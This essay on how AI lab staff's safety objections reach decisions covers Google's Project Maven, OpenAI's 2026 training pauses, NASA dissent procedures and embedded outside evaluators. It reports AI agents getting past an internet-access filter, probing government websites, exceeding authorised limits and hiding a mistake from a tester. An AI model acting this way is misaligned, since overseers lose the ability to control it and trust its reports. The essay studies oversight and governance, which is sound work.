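In 2017 the US Defense Department started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage, and Google became a contractor. Many employees learned of this only in early 2018. About 4,000 of them signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google should not be "in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract. Within a week, Pichai published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

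No accident had forced Google to act, so the employees' objections were probably the main reason for its decision, though press coverage helped. The signatories made up only about 5 per cent of the workforce, but Google needed AI researchers more than it needed the contract, which was reportedly worth as little as $9 million at first. Their objection was also mainly moral, so thousands of employees could share it without having tested a model, whereas a tester may be the only person who has seen the behaviour she objects to.

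Other contractors took over the work, as one would expect from the race rationale. In February 2025 Google removed the passage on weapons from its principles, ending a victory for employees that had lasted less than seven years. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, cited a global competition for leadership in AI and said that democracies should lead. The employees' bargaining position seems to have weakened in the meantime, since Google dismissed about 50 people in 2024 after protests against a cloud contract with Israel.

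### A letter from 1,100 lab employees

More than 1,100 employees of AI labs signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, including the hundreds of OpenAI staff who asked the government for rules to slow AI down. They objected to the speed of the whole industry, so no manager at any one lab could grant their request.

Two months later Amodei called his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which suggests that he had noticed the letter. He said he changed his mind because of faster progress and the Hugging Face attack. But the letter may have made his decision easier, since a chief executive who wants to slow down needs to know that his researchers won't leave for a faster rival. The government's response fell well short of what the signatories wanted. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors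 that doesn't require anyone to slow down.

Staff warnings can also help outsiders put pressure on a lab. In its complaint against OpenAI, the California Attorney General's office quotes "current and former employees" on the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. A warning may therefore count against a lab in court even if it didn't change the lab's decision.

### OpenAI's pauses

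According to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI's first pause followed the Hugging Face attack, which the company called a "warning shot". On 18 August OpenAI said it had stopped some of the reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. According to its September post *Path to Astra*, it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

The second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. By 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models that involved tools, until it was confident in new safeguards. The Press Trust of India linked this pause to the chatbot incident, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

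Both pauses came after something had gone wrong. Researchers inside OpenAI may have been asking for a pause all along and persuaded the company only after the incidents, but neither the company nor the press has reported this. Outside pressure was also growing. California's attorney general opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

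The complaint also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. We don't know how serious most of these incidents were, or whether anyone asked for a pause after them. An OpenAI spokesman told reporters that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem, and that every major lab had found it too. If the figure is right, we would learn more from the incidents that didn't lead to a pause than from those that did.

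### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. This is the best evidence that judgement inside a lab can stop a launch, because OpenAI found the problem itself and gave up a product it had been ready to sell.

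However, the decision came only days after the second pause, when investigators were already asking questions. In June, the same test results might have led to only a paragraph in a safety report. After July, everyone at OpenAI knew what could happen when agents went beyond their instructions.

The case also differs from the GPT-4o update of April 2025 because GPT-6.1 Astra failed tests, while the designers who tried the GPT-4o update had only a feeling that something was off. OpenAI could have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without giving unmeasured doubts any more weight than it did in April 2025. The tester's finding comes from a few long sessions and doesn't affect any score, so her objection is more like the designers' feeling than a failed test.

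In these four cases, no one has publicly identified a researcher whose objection alone changed a lab's decision. There may be many such people, since quiet successes rarely become public. But if a lab wants one person's objection to count before there is a protest or an accident, it will probably need a procedure for that.

### Letting anyone stop the work

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and other organisations that did dangerous work with surprisingly few accidents. These became known as high-reliability organisations. On a carrier, even the most junior sailor can halt flight operations. The organisational theorist Karl Weick helped popularise a story about a seaman who reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in.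 The commander diverted aircraft to bases on land while the crew searched, and the next day praised the seaman at a ceremony on deck.

Someone with the authority to stop work makes the first decision when they object, which protects their judgement from rejection, at least for a while. Praising someone for an inconvenient report also makes others less likely to keep quiet. These organisations also treat small anomalies as signs of larger trouble, which could help a safety judgement form in the first place. For example, a tester there wouldn't file a hidden mistake as an ordinary bug.

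The evidence is mostly observational. The researchers chose organisations that already had good records, so they couldn't show that these habits made the organisations safe. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan found a series of near-accidents in the US nuclear weapons system, which had looked extremely reliable from outside. An aircraft carrier also launches and lands planes many times a day, so a false alarm causes little delay and the crew soon learn whether an alarm was justified. A lab that stops a release may lose weeks and never learn whether the objection was justified.

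If each of the 50 reviewers imagined earlier had a permanent veto and was wrong 2 per cent of the time, they would block 64 per cent of safe models. Toyota's factories use a gentler system. A worker who sees a fault pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops only if they can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of that section.

A lab could let any reviewer delay a release for three days while colleagues outside the launch team examined her evidence. Suppose they dismissed nine out of ten mistaken objections. The chance that a safe model would be held up for longer would then be

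1 − 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 0.10

or about 10 per cent instead of 64. Most safe releases would still lose three days. The check would also dismiss some sound objections. If the colleagues recognised a sound objection four times out of five, a tester who was right but alone would fail one time in five. If two testers raised the same problem and different colleagues checked each report, both would fail only one time in 25.

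### NASA's formal dissent

After the loss of Columbia, the accident board recommended that NASA set up a technical authority with its own funding and no responsibility for the schedule. It would control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver. Under this system, Mulloy couldn't have waived his own launch constraint six times before Challenger. NASA created the authority and reorganised it in 2006, giving engineering, safety and medical staff a way to reach NASA's leaders without going through programme managers.

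NASA also adopted a formal process for dissent. Someone who thinks a disagreement is important enough can ask for a record of it. The two sides write down the facts they agree on and why they disagree, and take this to the next level of management. The dissenter can appeal as far as the head of the agency. The process mainly prevents judgements from failing to reach senior managers, as the Thiokol engineers' objections did. It may also help people who would otherwise stay silent, because dissent is officially part of the job.

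In June 2006, NASA's head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, recommended delaying the launch of the shuttle Discovery until NASA had redesigned some pieces of foam that might break off the fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He reasoned that the crew could shelter at the space station if foam damaged the shuttle, and that a delay would mean rushing later flights. O'Connor and Scolese accepted that the crew would have a refuge and didn't try to block the launch. The shuttle returned safely, though one safe flight is weak evidence of who was right.

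The dissent process changed how Griffin reached that decision, but not the decision itself. He knew who disagreed with him and why, and he answered with reasons that applied to that flight. By the definition used here, he probably didn't override their judgement.

Doubts about safety did prevail in 2024, after several thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule as it carried two astronauts to the space station. Boeing argued that the capsule could bring them home, but NASA's engineers couldn't agree on how the thrusters would behave, and in August the agency decided to send the capsule back empty. It landed without trouble, and the astronauts, who had expected to be away for about eight days, spent more than nine months in space. The people who wanted to fly had to show that it was safe, the reverse of the burden of proof on the night before the Challenger launch.

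We can't credit the dissent process alone for NASA's decision, because the agency could also bring the astronauts home on a SpaceX capsule. Managers can listen to doubts more easily when they have another way to get what they need. A lab that has promised investors a model by October may not have an alternative.

### A dissenter who means it

Labs could try to guarantee disagreement by appointing someone to argue against each release. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers tested a version of this in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). Some groups included a person who sincerely disagreed with the majority, while others had someone play devil's advocate. Groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions, and none of the three versions of the devil's advocate role worked as well. In a related experiment, a devil's advocate led people to think of more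 arguments for the view they already held.

One explanation is that everybody knows the devil's advocate will stop objecting when the meeting ends. A sincere dissenter can be persuaded, so the others have a reason to find out what would persuade her. She also makes it easier for other doubters to speak, much as one ally did in Asch's experiment, and may help colleagues form a judgement they wouldn't otherwise have formed.

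These experiments measured the ideas people produced, so we can't infer from them whether a group under pressure would make a safer decision. A 1990 meta-analysis by Charles Schwenk found that people made better decisions after a devil's advocate had criticised a plan than after only receiving an expert's recommendation. Appointing an advocate is therefore reasonable when nobody in the room has doubts, but it is a poor substitute for hearing from someone who has doubts and is keeping quiet.

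Kroll and colleagues recommend that AI developers give safety staff dedicated senior roles and accept and reward "curmudgeons", people who criticise everything out of habit. Their advice comes from the study of past disasters, not from trials at AI companies. When a curmudgeon objects to almost every release, her colleagues learn little from her next objection. If she opposes 95 per cent of unsafe models and 90 per cent of safe ones, her objection hardly changes the odds that a model is unsafe, though the specific faults she finds are still useful.

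Constant disagreement may also make a team worse at its work. In 2003 Carsten De Dreu and Laurie Weingart combined the results of earlier studies and found that teams with more disagreement about their tasks tended to perform worse. A larger meta-analysis in 2012 found almost no relationship on average. Neither result shows whether disagreement affects performance, because a failing project also gives people more to argue about.

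### An answer in writing

In the three disasters that Barkett and colleagues studied, people raised concerns through the proper channels, and managers followed procedure when overruling them. Barkett and colleagues propose that labs record every safety objection, answer it in writing and pass it up through people who aren't under pressure to launch. They also want safety staff to be able to halt a release without the same managers overruling them.

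If managers had to reply to objections in writing, researchers' judgements wouldn't get lost. Leon Ray's memos about the shuttle's joints apparently received no answer, so nobody had to explain why NASA kept the design. Written replies can also show anyone who reads the file that a rationale doesn't depend on the facts, as when managers answer five different objections, about five different models, with the same sentence about careless rivals.

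But Barkett and colleagues haven't tested the proposal, and managers can write a polite reply without changing anything. Since 1971, US diplomats have been able to object to a policy through the State Department's Dissent Channel and expect a reply from senior officials. In July 2021, 23 diplomats used it to warn that Kabul could fall soon after American troops left Afghanistan. The secretary of state read their cable and the department replied, but the channel couldn't ensure that he acted on the warning quickly enough. The Taliban took the city a month later, before most of the evacuation had taken place.

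Replying to objections would take fairly little time. If 50 reviewers each filed two objections to a release, and each answer took three hours, the total would be 300 hours, or less than two months of one person's time. The legal cost could be higher, because a lawyer might later use the rejected warnings as evidence in court. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) interviewed eight people who worked on the risks of complex systems. They report that some organisations had avoided looking for hazards so that nobody could blame them for what they found. A rule meant to preserve safety judgements could therefore discourage people from assessing hazards.

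One of those eight had worked at a company where staff could submit papers on possible failures. If the failure later happened, the person who had predicted it received a bonus. The bonus rewards people for speaking up, but it pays nothing to someone whose warning leads the company to prevent the failure. A lab would do better to pay for well-supported reports, whether or not the failure happens. One recollection from a small set of interviews can't show whether the bonus worked.

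### Outsiders inside the labs

After Amodei and Altman promised in September to admit outside evaluators, their companies did so on different terms. Anthropic began with the consulting firm Accenture. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each said they expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Anthropic also acknowledged that nobody had yet settled what evaluators should see or who should pay them.

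On 15 October Anthropic went further and gave six people from METR about the same access as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants evaluators to understand its systems almost as well as it does.

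OpenAI's November agreements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers four organisations, each with a defined task, and includes procedures for disputes and conflicts of interest. Apollo Research studies whether models secretly work against their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Under its terms, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

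| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What evaluators can see | Roughly what internal risk teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Whom they can talk to | Staff in general | Approved staff; others only once OpenAI is involved |
| What they can publish | Their findings, without Anthropic's approval but with redactions in agreed categories | Two reports, after OpenAI has requested any redactions of confidential information |
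| What they can do about a disagreement | Say publicly that the redactions are excessive | Explain how redactions, or OpenAI's refusal to confirm what staff told them, limit their conclusions |

The tester could walk over to METR's desks at Anthropic and describe her long sessions, but at OpenAI the company would learn about the conversation early on unless she was on the approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told the radio station that none of OpenAI's assessors could read the company's internal messages, which might have shown them what staff tell one another. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

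Embedded evaluators provide a second way for a safety judgement to reach people outside the lab, so it is less likely to get lost. They can also notice problems that insiders have missed. The best evidence comes from a trial at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August, in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the company's system for monitoring its agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the evaluators found several new weaknesses. OpenAI said that it had fixed those affecting its working safeguards, though the evaluators hadn't verified this. The company received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary.

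Two people found real faults in three weeks, which is impressive for such a small trial. But OpenAI had a strong incentive to fix weaknesses in its own monitoring, and the fixes don't appear to have delayed a launch. We still don't know what would happen if evaluators told a lab to hold back a profitable model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions. None of the published terms lets an evaluator stop a release, so a lab can still reject evaluators' advice, although they can make doing so more embarrassing for the lab.

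Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. Even with legal authority, which METR lacks, bank examiners have a mixed record. In 2009 the finance professor David Beim studied how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervised banks and found that its staff were often too deferential to the banks and afraid to contradict their own bosses. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors.

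Evaluators who spend months inside a lab may also come to share its story, especially if they arrive with the same ideas about AI. Money could also influence them. Mowshowitz thinks the work of Goodfire, another of OpenAI's four assessors, looks a lot like contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused, which he counts in Goodfire's favour.

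The main drawback for the labs is the risk to their secrets. METR works with several companies, and an evaluator who learned how one lab builds its models could unintentionally help another. Protecting those secrets justifies some redactions, but a lab could easily use it as an excuse to redact too much.

### California's whistleblower law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, gives some legal protection to employees who fear for their jobs. It covers those whose work is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting certain dangers, or use contracts to stop them from reporting those dangers, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to investigate.

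The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report and inform the company's directors at least every quarter. These rules address the problem of staff staying silent, and the reports to directors make it harder for a warning to be overlooked. The monthly update is a weak form of written answer, since the company has to say what it is doing about the report.

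The tester's job would probably qualify her for protection, but her concern might not be covered. She would need reasonable cause to believe that her lab had broken the act, or that its activities posed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that hides a mistake in a few long sessions falls far short of that, even if she thinks the behaviour could lead to harm on that scale.

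The act also doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators among the people an employee can safely report to, so it may not have covered the kind of contact with METR that Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him for.

Legal protection helps less if employees don't expect it to work. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied how large corporate frauds in the United States came to light in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). In 82 per cent of cases where they could identify the employee who spoke up, that employee said the company had dismissed them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare, where the law often lets whistleblowers share the money the government recovers, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Healthcare differs in other ways too, but the gap suggests rewards may encourage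 people to come forward. SB 53 offers no reward, and a researcher with valuable shares in her lab could lose far more by speaking up than a court would give back.
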